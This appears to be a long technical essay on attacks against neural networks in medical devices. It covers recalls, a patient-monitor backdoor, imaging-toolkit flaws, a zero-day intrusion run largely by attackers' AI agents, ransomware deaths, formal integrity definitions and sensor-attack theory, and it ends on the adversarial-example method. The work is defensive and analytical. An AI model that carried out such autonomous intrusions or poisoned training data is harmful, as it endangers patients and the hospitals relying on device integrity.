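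Mitra and colleagues found two recalls involving insulin pumps. A Class 1 recall, which affected more than 90,000 users, concerned a possible security flaw in using remote controllers with the pumps. A Class 2 recall covered more than 64,000 pumps because an unauthorised person nearby might connect by radio, change the settings and control the insulin delivery. Both flaws would allow direct attacks on a pump, whether or not it used a neural network.

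Both recalls are evidence that many devices were vulnerable, but the size of a recall depends on how many units a company sold, not on how many an attacker reached. The Dario glucose app had a larger recall, of 126,271 units, because an ordinary programming mistake meant some versions could record the same blood glucose reading twice.

Security recalls have continued in 2026, several of them for software that displays or stores patient data. *FDA Recalls IntelePACS Software Over Cyber Risk* (Yesil, 2026) describes a Class 2 recall of a system that hospitals use to archive and view scans. An attacker could take over an administrator's session, then alter or delete study data and lock out legitimate users. Yesil mentions no actual attack. Diagnostic software that reads from the archive would receive any altered images.

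In July, GE HealthCare sent customers an urgent correction for a security vulnerability in its Portrait Core Services software. The FDA attributes the vulnerability to software design. Another GE recall this year covers more than 2,000 image viewers worldwide, according to Murphy in *'Cybersecurity vulnerability' spurs FDA recall of GE HealthCare image viewers*. GE's interim advice included making sure that users log out of unattended viewers, so at least part of the danger comes from people with physical access to them.

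### Why 1,460 adverse events are not 1,460 attacks

The FDA also collects adverse event reports from manufacturers, hospitals and the public about devices that may have malfunctioned or contributed to an injury or death. Mitra and colleagues found more than 1,460 such reports about AI-enabled devices from 2015 to 2024. About 92% described malfunctions and 7.8%, or roughly 114, described injuries.

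The most common problem was poor image quality, with 421 reports. Another 103 reports concerned false negatives, in which the device missed something, and 73 concerned high readings. The type of problem was not available in 295 reports. Individual reports describe a heart monitor that missed an abnormal rhythm because of a Bluetooth fault, an algorithm that dismissed an episode of atrial fibrillation as false, and a glucose meter that gave higher readings than a hospital's. Each has an ordinary explanation, such as a lost connection, a classification error or a bad sensor.

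Mitra and colleagues caution that finding the root cause of an event requires investigating its circumstances in detail. The reports usually describe what somebody noticed, not what caused it. Nobody can calculate a failure rate from them either, because nobody knows how many events go unreported or how many times people used the devices.

For the same reason, the reports cannot rule out attacks. Unless somebody suspected tampering and could check for it, glucose readings raised by an attacker would probably appear under "high readings", and a tumour hidden by an attacker would appear as a false negative.

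Mitra and colleagues cite another study of adverse events in the database, in which over 80% of the reports on AI-enabled devices involved problems in acquiring data. If bad inputs often get through by accident, a device may well accept deliberately bad ones too, though an attacker would still need access to the data.

### A patient monitor with a backdoor

In January 2025, the FDA warned about the Contec CMS8000, a bedside monitor that displays vital signs such as heartbeat, temperature and blood pressure. The FDA's notice, *Cybersecurity Vulnerabilities with Certain Patient Monitors from Contec and Epsimed* (2025), lists three problems: an unauthorised person might control the monitor remotely, its software contained a backdoor (a hidden function that bypasses security controls), and it began sending patient data out of the hospital once connected to the internet. An attacker could exploit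 all the vulnerable monitors on a network at the same time.

The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) examined three versions of the monitor's software and found the backdoor and the leak of patient data in all of them, according to its report *Contec CMS8000 Contains a Backdoor*. This evidence is stronger than a survey of documents because CISA studied the software itself. The backdoor used a hard-coded network address. The Record's *FDA, CISA warn of backdoor in popular patient monitor* quotes CISA's warning that a malfunctioning monitor could lead staff to respond wrongly to a patient's vital signs.

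The FDA knew of no cybersecurity incidents, injuries or deaths related to the flaws. That is a little odd, because the monitor sends out patient data by design, which is already a loss of confidentiality. The evidence does show that readings could be altered, but not that any have been.

Contec released a patch in July 2025 that removed the monitor's networking. This blocks attacks over the network but also stops nurses from watching the patient from another room. Until a hospital could install the patch, the FDA advised unplugging the network cable and switching off any wireless connection. It also told clinicians to check whether the displayed values matched the patient's condition. That check works best for large errors, because a small change in blood pressure may not be visible at the bedside.

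Any neural network that took this monitor's readings as input would inherit the problem.

### A shared component in imaging software

Medical images travel between scanners, archives and workstations in a common format called DICOM. Many manufacturers handle the format by building in DCMTK, a free toolkit from the German institute OFFIS. In May 2026, the independent researcher Abhinav Agarwal reported five vulnerabilities in DCMTK.

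*OFFIS DCMTK* (Agarwal, 2026) describes flaws that could let an intruder read records from the list of scheduled examinations, crash imaging services or exhaust their memory. A malicious image server could also make a computer that fetches images from it write files outside the intended folder. Most of these flaws affect confidentiality or availability. The file-writing flaw could affect integrity, but none of the findings shows that anyone changed a diagnosis.

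Hospitals may find it hard to learn whether the flaws in the DICOM toolkit DCMTK affect them. Paubox's *dicom toolkit flaws raise security concerns for medical imaging software* reports Agarwal's warning that many organisations may run the toolkit inside other products without realising it. Philips told customers in July that it was following the matter and described the toolkit as extensively used in imaging software (*Security Advisories*, 2026). CISA published another advisory on DCMTK on 1 December, listed in Japan's JVN (2026).

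### An intrusion through medical-imaging software

The MONAI Label case goes further because an attacker broke into a system in use. MONAI Label is a server program that research teams use to label medical scans and train neural networks on them. According to The Hacker News' *Attackers' AI Agents Found a Zero-Day in Medical-Imaging Software* (2026), attackers used a flaw in the program to take full control of a university server in September 2026. The program ran without a login by default, so anyone who could reach it over the network could use the flaw.

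AI agents carried out most of the campaign. Their operator gave them a list of addresses at universities in East Asia and the goal of gaining control of a machine, and let them choose the methods. Amazon's security team reconstructed the campaign after finding the operator's control panel on the internet without a password. The team linked the operator to China with moderate confidence but did not identify a known group or establish that a government was involved.

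The agents often failed. Help Net Security's *Open-source AI pentesting framework Cairn keeps turning up in real-world attacks* (2026) reports that they spent about 16 hours attacking one database server and more than six hours trying over 30,000 username and password combinations, both without success. But with the imaging program, they went from exploring its functions to writing files on the server in about 11 minutes, and they gained full control in a later session. The flaw they exploited was a zero-day, meaning the program's maintainers did not yet know about it and had no fix.

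Amazon believes the attacker also broke into a second university through the same program, but has not confirmed it. Amazon did not report any theft of images or patient data (Infobae, *Amazon identifica falla en un software médico*, 2026). These accounts also do not describe changes to a neural network.

This incident therefore affected a research server, not a device treating patients. It is still relevant because teams use such servers to prepare training examples for neural networks. An intruder with full control could in principle alter the labels or the trained network, and a hospital might receive the compromised network much later.

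### How AI changes the time available to patch

A hospital is safe from a newly published flaw only if it installs the fix before somebody can attack. Count the days from publication. If attackers have a working exploit on day a and the hospital installs the fix on day p, the device is open to attack for

p − a days

Suppose a hospital takes 60 days to patch a device after a vulnerability is published. If attackers need 30 days to build an exploit, the device is exposed for 30 days. If AI cuts their work to one day, it is exposed for 59 days, even though the hospital is no slower. With a zero-day, attacks begin before publication, so the device is exposed for more than 60 days.

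Attackers do sometimes work this fast. *Attackers move swiftly to exploit flaws in OpenEMR* (Starks, 2026) reports that the first attacks on newly disclosed flaws in OpenEMR, a widely used patient-records program, came within 24 hours. OpenEMR is not a medical device, and quick attacks don't prove that the attackers used AI. Other cases offer more direct evidence of AI use. In May, Google's researchers found a criminal zero-day exploit that AI had probably helped to build, according to *Google researchers uncover criminal zero-day exploit likely built with AI* (Help Net Security, 2026). Other attackers have used Cairn, the framework that ran the agents in the MONAI Label case. *Amazon says AI agents found zero-day flaw in 11 minutes* (UA.News) cites an investigation by the security company Palo Alto Networks that found 25 autonomous operations against at least 19 organisations in semiconductors,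 defence and civil society. The agents compromised at least ten of these organisations.

Defenders have the same tools. Agarwal found the DCMTK flaws with AI-assisted testing and told the maintainers, who committed the first fix the next day and the rest by 29 May. But when CISA published its advisory on 30 June, the maintainers had not yet put the fixes into a regular release. Users had to take the latest development version or apply the changes themselves, which is difficult for a hospital that may not know it has the toolkit.

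The MONAI Label fix was similarly slow. The maintainers added it to the public source code on 19 October, about six weeks after the attacks began. On 21 November, The Hacker News found no corrected version to install. On 26 November, 79 days after the first attacks, Suriq's *MONAI Label CVE-2026-133968* (Jack, 2026) advised users to upgrade to version 0.8.8. By then, CISA had added the flaw to its list of flaws that attackers are known to use.

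A fix in public source code can also help attackers, since they can compare the old and new versions to find the vulnerability. AI should make this comparison easier.

Writing the fix is only part of the delay in patching a medical device. Philips, for example, allows changes to its products' software, including security patches, only through procedures it has verified, validated and authorised. AI might shorten this testing too, but if it speeds up attacks more than it speeds up testing, release and installation, attackers will have longer to exploit unpatched devices. Hospitals would then depend more on measures they can take immediately, such as disconnecting a device from the network or limiting what can communicate with it.

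### Deaths during ransomware attacks

The clearest evidence that cyber-attacks kill patients comes from ransomware attacks on American hospitals. In *Hacked to Death?*, McGlave, Neprash and Nikpay (2023) linked a database of these attacks to claims from Medicare, the public insurance programme that mainly covers people over 65, to track admissions and deaths around the time of each attack.

The hospitals treated 17% to 25% fewer patients in the first week of an attack. Turning ambulances away changes a hospital's mix of patients, which can distort comparisons of death rates, so the researchers looked at people who were already in hospital when the attack began. About three in 100 such patients would ordinarily die in hospital, compared with about four in 100 during an attack. The researchers estimated that the attacks killed between 42 and 67 Medicare patients from 2016 to 2021.

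This is a statistical estimate, so it doesn't identify which patients would have lived. It also leaves out patients with other insurance, so the true number of deaths is probably higher. The study is strong evidence for the general claim that a cyber-attack can be a safety problem.

However, the study concerns lost availability, meaning that staff could not use records, test results or equipment they normally relied on. It does not cover how often attackers alter a neural network's output, so its death toll is not evidence that they do.

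### Has a tampered inference harmed a patient?

The accounts of the Contec monitor, the DCMTK flaws, the IntelePACS recall and the MONAI Label intrusion mention no patient harmed by a tampered inference. Elnawawy and colleagues knew of no real attack on the type of glucose system they studied. A confirmed case of harm may exist elsewhere. If none does, either such harm is very rare or people fail to recognise it.

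Attacks that harm patients by tampering with a neural network's output are likely to be rare. Few neural networks control treatment directly, and most attackers seem to want something else. A ransomware gang earns money by making an attack obvious. The operator in the MONAI Label case asked for control of a machine, and other users of the same framework stole payment-card records. An attacker gains nothing by secretly changing a stranger's diagnosis, unless they mean to extort the hospital or hurt that particular person. Someone who wants to hurt a patient may have easier ways to do it.

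Attacks on inference may also have gone undetected. Researchers can compare deaths before and after a ransomware attack because they know when it started, but they have no such date for a secret change to an inference. The harm could also look ordinary, since low blood sugar is a common danger of insulin treatment and doctors sometimes miss tumours without anyone interfering. An investigator would have to suspect an attack and then check the original measurement, which the hospital may not have kept.

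A simple calculation shows how much depends on detection. If n patients have been harmed and each case has a probability d of being recognised and confirmed, the probability that nobody has confirmed any is

P(none confirmed) = (1 − d)ⁿ

If investigators would recognise half of all cases in which an attack harmed a patient, the chance of confirming none out of five would be only about 3%, so the absence of confirmed cases would be good evidence that there were very few. If they would recognise only one case in 100, the chance of confirming none would be about 37% with 100 cases, and would fall to 5% only at about 300 cases. Nobody has measured the share of cases that investigators would recognise, so these figures are illustrations and not estimates of how many patients attackers have harmed.

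The formula also treats each case as separate. An attack that made hundreds of pumps give overdoses on one night would attract investigators, and finding one case would lead them to others. Harm on that scale is unlikely to have gone unnoticed, though a single overdose could more easily pass for an accident.

The two explanations for the lack of confirmed attacks probably carry different weight for different devices. Few systems use a neural network to set a dose, so rarity explains a good deal in their case. Diagnostic imaging software is far more common, and the harm from a missed finding may appear months later, when nobody thinks to check the image for tampering. The lack of confirmed cases is therefore much weaker evidence of safety for imaging software.

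## What it means for an inference to be free from attacker influence

In *Cyber-Security of Neural Networks in Medical Devices*, Becker requires that attackers not influence a device's inferences. This is hard to test until the manufacturer knows which output counts, what to compare it with and which attackers to consider. If an attacker falsifies a glucose reading, for example, the network can work as designed and the patient can still get the wrong dose. Computer scientists have been developing definitions that can deal with such cases since the 1970s, mostly for military computers and later for vehicles and water systems.

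### The delivered output and the ways to change it

The formula y = f(x; w) describes the network alone. What reaches the patient also depends on the rest of the device. Let m be the measurement that the device takes or receives, w the weights, and c the state of its code and hardware, including the preprocessing program and the contents of memory. The output that the device delivers to the pump or the screen is then

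d = F(m, w, c)

Here d includes both the value and the time of delivery, because two units of insulin at 22:00 are a different treatment from two units at midnight.

| Where an attacker can act | Example |
|---|---|
| Input (m) | A false glucose reading reaches the phone |
| Weights (w) | An intruder changes the stored numbers |
| Computation (c) | An intruder alters the program that runs the network |
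| Delivered output (d) | The network computes two units, but the pump receives a command for five |
| Timing | A flood of network messages slows the processor, and the output arrives late |
| Training or updates | Someone tampers with the training examples, and the device ships with harmful weights |

Tampering with training happens months before the inference, perhaps at another company, but it still reaches the patient through w.

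Attacker influence is any difference between d′, the output that the device delivers under attack, and d, the output that the same device would have delivered to the same patient at the same moment without the attack. Nobody observes both outputs, so an investigator has to reconstruct one of them, for instance by rerunning the inference on a trustworthy copy of the measurement.

Freedom from attacker influence is harder to define when the device treats the patient continuously. If an attacker causes one excessive insulin dose at 22:00, the patient's glucose falls, and the reading at 23:00 is genuine but different from what it would have been without the attack. The inference at 23:00 is free from influence when judged alone, because the device responds correctly to a true reading, but not when compared with a night without an attack. A manufacturer therefore has to say whether a claim of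 freedom from influence covers single inferences or a whole period of treatment.

The strict form of inference integrity is then

d′ = d for every measurement and every attack in the class 𝒜

where 𝒜 contains everything that a stated group of attackers could do. "Every measurement" is a strong condition. If an intruder changes the weights so that the network misreads one heart trace in a million, the device has lost this property even if no patient has yet produced such a trace.

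### Noninterference

Strict freedom from attacker influence is an instance of noninterference, which Joseph Goguen and José Meseguer introduced in *Security Policies and Security Models* (1982). One party does not interfere with another if nothing the first does can affect what the second sees. Mantel (2011) notes in *Information Flow and Noninterference* that the definition can express both confidentiality and integrity. Confidentiality requires that the secret not affect what an outsider sees, while integrity requires that the outsider not affect the protected output.

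Rushby (1992), in *Noninterference, Transitivity, and Channel-Control Security Policies*, gives a version that is easy to apply to a device. He treats a system as a machine that starts in a fixed state and moves to a new one with each action. To test for interference, take any sequence of actions, delete those of the untrusted party, and compare the outputs:

output after α = output after purge(α)

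where α is the full sequence and purge(α) is what remains after the deletion.

Suppose a ventilator receives pressure samples from its own sensor and status requests from the hospital network. One possible sequence is:

1. pressure sample, 20
2. status request
3. pressure sample, 21
4. status request
5. propose a setting

The purged sequence contains only steps 1, 3 and 5. If the network is not to interfere with the inference, the ventilator must propose the same setting for the full and purged sequences. The same must hold for every other sequence and its purged version, including a sequence with a million status requests. This condition could fail even if nobody tampers with the sensor or the weights. For instance, the requests might fill memory that the pressure samples also use, so that the oldest samples are lost and the neural network uses only the rest.

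No one can try every sequence of actions, but Rushby's unwinding theorem guarantees the result if three conditions hold for single steps. For the ventilator, these are roughly that the proposed setting depends only on the protected part of the machine's state, that a status request leaves that part unchanged, and that if two states have the same protected part, they still do after the same action in both. An engineer can therefore check each type of action instead of each sequence.

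A proof of this kind covers only what the model includes. If the model records the proposed settings but not their delivery times, a ventilator will pass even if a flood of requests severely delays its output. Most devices also can't deliver outputs at exactly equal times, since timing on any shared processor varies by a few thousandths of a second. A sensible requirement would therefore set a deadline and treat all outputs that meet it as equally timely.

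Noninterference relates at least two runs of the system, which makes it a hyperproperty. According to *Logics and Algorithms for Hyperproperties* (2025), Clarkson and Schneider coined the term in 2008, though research on such properties began long before. A log of one night's treatment, however detailed, cannot establish noninterference because it doesn't show what would have happened without the status requests. A tester can replay the same measurements with and without the requests, but this covers only the requests the tester thought of.

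Complete separation would also make many devices useless. A hospital wants to install software updates over the network, and an update is meant to change later outputs. Rushby deals with such cases by allowing influence only through a named intermediary. His example is an encryption unit in which messages from the private side may reach the public side only through the encryption device or a controlled bypass for addresses. A ventilator could similarly allow the network to affect the weights only through a component that checks each update. Deciding what that component must check is a separate problem, as Rushby says of his own example.

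### The Biba model

Noninterference defines a result without saying how to achieve it. An older model, by Kenneth Biba, consists of rules that a computer can enforce. It comes from MITRE's *Integrity Considerations for Secure Computer Systems* (1977), a report for the US Air Force. Biba gives each program and each piece of data an integrity level. In the strictest of his policies:

- A program may read only data at its own level or higher.
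- A program may change only data at its own level or lower.
- A program may call on only those programs at its own level or lower.

Suppose data passes along a chain of programs, each of which reads one item and writes the next. The first rule keeps each program's level no higher than that of the item it reads, and the second keeps the level of the item it writes no higher than the program's own. The level therefore never rises along the chain, so nothing from a low level can affect anything at a higher one.

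In an insulin system, the dosing program and the weights would have the highest integrity level, and a program that draws the user's graphs would have a lower one. The dosing program could write to the graph program's data, but the graph program could not change the weights. If an attacker took over the graph program, the weights would still be safe, provided that the component enforcing these rules worked.

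If the glucose readings come from another company's sensor over a radio link, the manufacturer may have good reason to give them a low level. The strict policy then stops the dosing program from reading them, so the system can't dose at all.

Biba describes two alternatives. Under the low-water mark policy, a program may read low-integrity data, but its own integrity level then drops to match. After its first glucose reading, the dosing program would lose the right to command the pump until it was restarted. Biba himself calls this policy's behaviour disagreeable. Under the ring policy, a program may read data of any level and keep its own level, but it becomes responsible for validating what it reads. Of the three policies, only this one could let such a system work, and the system's integrity would then depend on that validation.

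The 1977 report lists false data among the ways one part of a system can sabotage another. It compares a direct attack to an assault with a knife, and an indirect one to poison hidden in food. A false glucose reading is an indirect attack, because the dosing program does the damage by using the reading normally.

### Naming the attacker

A claim of integrity is incomplete unless it names a class of attackers. A useful description of that class states which parts of the system the attackers can reach, what they can do there, and for how long. For example, a ventilator may have inference integrity against "anyone on the hospital network who does not hold the manufacturer's signing key" but not against "anyone who can open the housing", a much stronger class of attacker.

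Some attackers are too strong for any design to stop. In *Design-Time Quantification of Integrity in Cyber-Physical-Systems*, Rothstein Morris, Murguia and Ochoa (2017) point out that an attacker who controls all the sensor and control signals, or can replace the controller's program, can drive a physical process to any state. They therefore consider attackers who control only some components.

Their main example has two water tanks and one hose. A controller should keep both tanks above a minimum level, and it fills the first tank whenever that one is low, even if the second is low too. The researchers worked out by hand what three attackers could do:

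- An attacker who controls the command to the hose can empty or overfill either tank.
- An attacker who controls the second tank's sensor can empty or overfill that tank but cannot affect the first.
- An attacker who controls the first tank's sensor can empty or overfill that tank and also empty the second.

The last result is less obvious than the others. By reporting that the first tank is always low, the attacker keeps the hose there while the second tank drains. When the researchers changed the controller to alternate between the tanks when both are low, the attacker could no longer empty the second tank. The sensor was as exposed as before, but an attacker who controlled it could do less harm. The example is a small mathematical model, not a medical device, but it shows why an analysis has to follow a false value through the whole system. An analysis of only the quantity that the sensor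 measures would have missed the danger to the second tank.

### What integrity does not include

Integrity differs from accuracy, which is how often the output is right. Biba compares a computer's integrity to that of a person who keeps to a code of behaviour, whether or not the code is good. A network that misses one tumour in ten has inference integrity if no attacker in the stated class can affect which tumours it misses. An intruder who secretly corrects a wrong diagnosis has violated integrity, even though the patient is better off.

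A network is robust if small changes in its input, whatever their cause, do not change its output much. If a network is not robust, attackers can look for adversarial examples, which are inputs altered, often only slightly, to produce a wrong output. Such a network can still have integrity if no attacker can reach its input. Robustness does not protect against a large false reading, because even a very robust network will compute the dose for whatever value it receives.

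Data is authentic if it comes from the claimed source and nobody has changed it on the way, but authentic data can still be wrong. For example, a genuine thermometer held against a hot drink sends an authentic reading that is not the patient's temperature. Rothstein Morris and colleagues cite Gollmann and Krotofil's argument that systems which control physical processes must also protect the truthfulness of sensor data and check whether it is plausible, neither of which the usual protections for software and communication do.

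Availability overlaps with integrity. An attacker who blanks the screen stops the device from delivering a diagnosis, which counts as influence under the strict definition. A manufacturer could instead promise that, under any attack in the class, the device delivers either the output it would have delivered without the attack or a clear signal that it has none. This promise is weaker than noninterference, but it rules out attacks that make the device deliver a plausible wrong result.

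Confidentiality concerns the flow of information in the opposite direction. The mathematics is similar, but the protection is not quite symmetrical. *Integrity*, a set of lecture notes from Purdue University, points out that a program must read a secret before leaking it, but can introduce bad data without reading anything. Restricting what a program reads can therefore prevent leaks, but it does not stop a faulty or malicious program from writing bad data.

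### Six hard cases

Suppose a network labels a dangerous heart rhythm as normal and no attacker is involved. The output is wrong and may kill the patient, but d′ and d are the same, so integrity is intact. Encryption would not have prevented this error, and the manufacturer has to address it through better training or a warning about the device's limits.

In the second case, an attacker alters a glucose reading from 210 to 211 mg/dL, but the device rounds the dose to two units either way, so this inference is free from the attacker's influence. The attacker has still violated the integrity of the data, and the same access might change the dose next time. An unchanged output is evidence about only one inference, because the device as a whole lacks inference integrity against this attacker if there is any reading for which a change would alter the output.

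The third case is a correct output that arrives too late. If an attacker delays a ventilator's warning by ten minutes, this is attacker influence under the definition used here, which includes the output's delivery time. Under a definition that includes only the output's value, it would be a loss of availability. Either classification is acceptable as long as some requirement covers the delay. If the warning is late because the processor is too slow, it is an ordinary design fault.

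Suppose someone tampered with the training examples, and the manufacturer unknowingly signed and shipped the resulting weights. The signature is genuine, and the device runs exactly what the manufacturer approved. If 𝒜 includes only attacks after shipping, the device's inference counts as free from attacker influence. It does not if 𝒜 also includes attacks on training, because the device must then be compared with the network that untampered examples would have produced. Biba's model does not settle which attacks 𝒜 should include, because it assumes that somebody has already verified the program's behaviour. The wider class is clearly the relevant one for the patient, but it is hard to apply. Nobody has the untampered network for comparison, and training twice on slightly different examples gives somewhat different networks even without an attacker.

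The false data may also come from the patient. A person with diabetes might tell an insulin app about a meal they have not eaten. If this is a mistake, there is no attacker. If they do it on purpose, perhaps to get more insulin, this misuse breaks the integrity claim only if 𝒜 includes the patient. Authentication can't help, because the entry comes from the authorised user. A manufacturer might reasonably leave patients out of the security claim, but it would still have to consider the risk of overdose as a safety hazard.

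An attacker who only reads glucose data has breached confidentiality but has not influenced any inference. The attacker may use the data to plan a later attack, which would count as influence. Reading the data could also influence an inference directly if it slowed the device enough to delay an output.

### When an attacker controls a sensor

Noninterference is a realistic aim for parts of a device that should not affect the output. *Relational Analysis of Sensor Attacks on Cyber-Physical Systems* (Xiang, Fulton and Chong, 2021) gives the example of a car whose steering and brakes should not depend on the cabin thermometer. But noninterference fails when an attacker can affect a sensor that the output is supposed to depend on.

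The proof is short. If the output depends on the sensor at all, there are two readings, m₁ and m₂, for which the device delivers different outputs:

F(m₁, w, c) ≠ F(m₂, w, c)

An attacker who controls the sensor can change the output by supplying m₂ when the true reading is m₁. The device can prevent this only by ignoring the sensor, and an insulin system that ignores glucose is useless. Signing the reading helps against an attacker who controls only the radio link, but not against one who controls the sensor, because the sensor produces the signature.

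This calls for a weaker property. Rothstein Morris and colleagues observe that an attacker may make a process deviate slightly without serious consequences. They measure control by counting the different values that an attacker could force after a given number of cycles. The count is useful for comparing designs, but it doesn't measure danger. An attacker who can choose among a hundred doses between 2.00 and 2.10 units can do less harm than one who can choose only between zero and ten units. The researchers therefore check separately whether the attacker can reach a critical state.

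Bounded influence limits the size of the change instead:

|d′ − d| ≤ B for every measurement and every attack in the class 𝒜

With B = 0.5, an attacker could turn a two-unit dose into anything from 1.5 to 2.5 units. Noninterference is the special case B = 0. The bound makes sense for numeric outputs such as doses and pressures. For a label such as "normal" or "dangerous rhythm", the bound has to apply to the score behind the label, and even a small change in a score near the threshold can switch the label.

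A bound on each inference can also be too weak, because small effects add up over time. If an attacker can add 0.2 units of insulin to every dose and the system doses every five minutes, the excess may reach 2.4 units in an hour. The controller would reduce later doses if the sensor reported falling glucose, but an attacker who controls the sensor can prevent it from reporting the fall. A manufacturer therefore needs a second bound on the total excess over several hours.

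A different requirement is that the output stay within a safe range, whatever the attacker does:

d′ ∈ S for every measurement and every attack in the class 𝒜

where S is the set of outputs that are safe for the patient at that moment. Neither property implies the other. An attacker might move a dose by only 0.5 units, but from just inside the safe range to just outside it. Or the safe range might run from zero to three units, and the attacker could move the dose anywhere within it, which would be safe for one dose but could be poor treatment.

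However, S depends on the patient's true condition, which the attacker may have hidden. Two units of insulin may be safe at a true glucose of 210 mg/dL and dangerous at 80. When its reading can't be trusted, the device has to use a range that is safe for every condition the patient might plausibly be in, and that range may be too narrow for effective treatment.

Xiang, Fulton and Chong define a related property, robustness of safety. It holds if an attacker who can give the compromised sensors any values cannot affect whether the system meets its safety requirement. An engineer can sometimes prove this without proving that the system is safe, which may be much harder. If someone later shows that the system is safe without an attack, then it is also safe under one.

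*Measuring Robustness in Cyber-Physical Systems under Sensor Attacks* (Xiang, Lanotte and colleagues, 2024) instead assumes that the attacker can shift a reading only by a limited amount, and measures how much safety margin is lost. In its introductory example, a car travelling at 100 km/h must start braking at least 40 metres before an obstacle and normally starts at 60 metres. If an attacker can falsify the distance by 10 metres without detection, the car starts braking at 50 metres, which is still safe but reduces the margin from 20 metres to 10. The paper defines robustness as the margin under attack divided by the margin without it, which is 0.5 in this example. A value of 1 would mean that the attack had not reduced the margin.

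For a medical device, the hard part of this approach is justifying the equivalent of the 10 metres, which means showing that the attacker cannot shift the reading further without the device detecting it. The safe limit also varies more than a braking distance does, because a pressure that one patient tolerates may injure another.

*Statistical Verification of Quantitative Hyperproperties* (2026) introduces a logic for stating graded properties of this kind in terms of averages, minima and maxima over many runs. The maximum is the relevant measure against an attacker who chooses the false value and its timing, because a small average can hide one very large error.

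### Three pressure sensors

Additional sensors can limit an attacker's influence that would otherwise be unbounded. Suppose a ventilator has three imperfect sensors that measure the same airway pressure and read 20, 21 and 22 cmH₂O (centimetres of water). The device has to combine these readings into one value for the network, and it could use the mean or the median (the middle value when the readings are in order).

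| Readings | Mean | Median |
|---|---|---|
| 20, 21, 22 (no attack) | 21 | 21 |
| 20, 21, 60 (one false reading) | 33.7 | 21 |
| 20, 21, 0 (one false reading) | 13.7 | 20 |
| 20, 60, 60 (two false readings) | 46.7 | 60 |

An attacker who controls one sensor can set the mean to any value, because the other two readings add up to 41 and a false reading of v makes the mean (41 + v)/3. A device could reject impossible values such as 5,000, but a false reading of 60 would still raise the mean by more than half.

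With the median, the same attacker can move the result by at most 1 cmH₂O from its original value. The median is 21 if v is above 21, 20 if v is below 20, and v itself otherwise, so it always lies between the two honest readings. The median therefore bounds the attacker's influence, but it does not satisfy noninterference, because a false reading of zero changes it from 21 to 20. The bound is the difference between the honest readings. If they had been 15 and 21, the attacker could have moved the result by as much as 6 cmH₂O.

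The median of three sensors protects against one false sensor but not two. An attacker who controls two sensors can set both to 60, or to any other value, and the median will be that value regardless of the honest sensor's reading.

The bound of 1 cmH₂O applies to the network's input, not to its output. If the network responds sharply to pressures around 20 cmH₂O, even this small change could alter the proposed setting substantially. Researchers can certify limits on this response for some networks, and the device would need such a limit to bound the change in the setting.

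The median protects against an attacker who controls only one of the three readings. If all three travel over the same cable or pass through the same chip, an attacker there controls all of them, and the median offers no protection, just as three identical channels offered none against a shared software flaw.

### Why fewer than half the sensors may be false

The three-sensor example is a simple case of a general theorem. Fawzi, Tabuada and Diggavi (2012), in *Secure estimation and control for cyber-physical systems under adversarial attacks*, ask when it is possible to work out the true state of a system although an attacker controls some of its sensors. They describe the system by two equations:

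x(t+1) = A x(t)

y(t) = C x(t) + e(t)

Here x is the state, a list of quantities such as pressures and flows. The matrix A describes how the state changes from one moment to the next, and C describes what each of the p sensors measures. The attacker adds the term e, which can take any value for a sensor under attack and is zero for every other sensor.

The theorem gives the exact condition for recovering the state from T successive readings when up to q sensors are under attack. Take any two different states and call the difference between them z. Without an attack, this difference would show up on some of the sensors at some time during the T readings. Recovery is possible if and only if, for every such z, it shows up on more than 2q sensors:

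|supp(Cz) ∪ supp(CAz) ∪ … ∪ supp(CA^(T−1)z)| > 2q

where supp means the set of sensors with a non-zero value.

To see why, suppose that states a and b produce different readings on only 2q sensors, and that q of these sensors report the readings for a while the other q report the readings for b. The true state could be a, with an attacker controlling the second group, or b, with an attacker controlling the first. Both explanations fit the data and require q false sensors, so no calculation can tell which is correct.

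A difference can't show up on more sensors than there are, so 2q must be smaller than p. An attacker who controls at least half the sensors can therefore always prevent recovery in this setting. The device can tolerate at most one false sensor out of three or four, and at most two out of five. Taking more readings does not raise this limit.

For an inference to be free from an attacker's influence, the attacker must control fewer than half of the sensors, but this isn't always enough. For example, a device might have two pressure sensors and one carbon dioxide sensor, in a model where neither quantity affects the other. If an attacker controls the carbon dioxide sensor, the two uncompromised pressure sensors can't help correct its readings. Fawzi and colleagues prove that almost all systems can tolerate attacks on any set of fewer than half of their sensors, in the sense that a system with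 randomly chosen matrices would practically always do so. This is limited reassurance for real devices, because engineers often design each sensor to respond to a single quantity, which puts many zeros into the matrices.

The theorem rests on several other assumptions:

- The system is linear, and the device knows A and C exactly.
- The honest sensors have no noise.
- The attacker controls the same sensors throughout, though the device does not know which.
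- The false values can be of any size, and the true state can be anything.

Patients fit the first two assumptions poorly. The effect of insulin on glucose varies between people and from day to day, and real sensors are noisy. With the readings 20, 21 and 22, exact recovery is impossible even without an attacker, so the median gives only a bound on the pressure. *Secure State Estimation* (2015) covers noisy measurements. The last assumption, in contrast, may make the limit stricter than necessary. Fawzi and colleagues note that a designer could use prior knowledge of the state, or a limit on the attacker's strength, but they do not pursue this. If an airway pressure of 60 is physically impossible at the current settings, for example, a device might reject two false readings of 60.

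Recovering the state also takes computing power. The best possible method looks for the smallest set of false sensors that would explain all the readings, and in general this becomes impractical as the number of sensors grows. Fawzi and colleagues therefore propose a faster one, which looks for the state that minimises the total size of the disagreements. For three sensors that measure the same pressure once, it picks the x that minimises

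|20 − x| + |21 − x| + |22 − x|

and the answer is the median, 21. The faster method may tolerate fewer false sensors than the best one in some systems, but with three identical sensors both tolerate one.

Many medical devices have far fewer sensors than the theorem requires. A continuous glucose monitor with a single sensor has p = 1, so the system cannot correct for even one false sensor from its readings alone. A fingertip meter provides a second reading, and if the two disagree widely, the wearer knows something is wrong. But with p = 2 the system still cannot correct for a false sensor, because the two readings don't show which one is false.

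## Attacks through false inputs

An attacker who can change a neural network's input can cause a wrong output in two ways. One is to supply a false measurement, which could just as easily cause an error by a conventional insulin calculator or a doctor who trusted the measurement. The other is to supply an adversarial example, an input altered, often only slightly, so that the network produces a wrong output even though the medical information is still there. For example, a cardiologist would see the same rhythm in a heart trace altered this way as in the original.

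As a rough test, if a competent person or a simple rule would get the right answer from the altered input, the network is too sensitive, and a better one might resist the attack. Otherwise, the problem is that the device accepted the data, and improving the network won't help much. Published experiments don't always distinguish between these two cases.

### How small changes add up

Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, gave a fast method for making adversarial examples. Where training adjusts the weights to reduce the network's error, the attack adjusts the input to increase it:

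x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓ ℓ(f(x; w), t))

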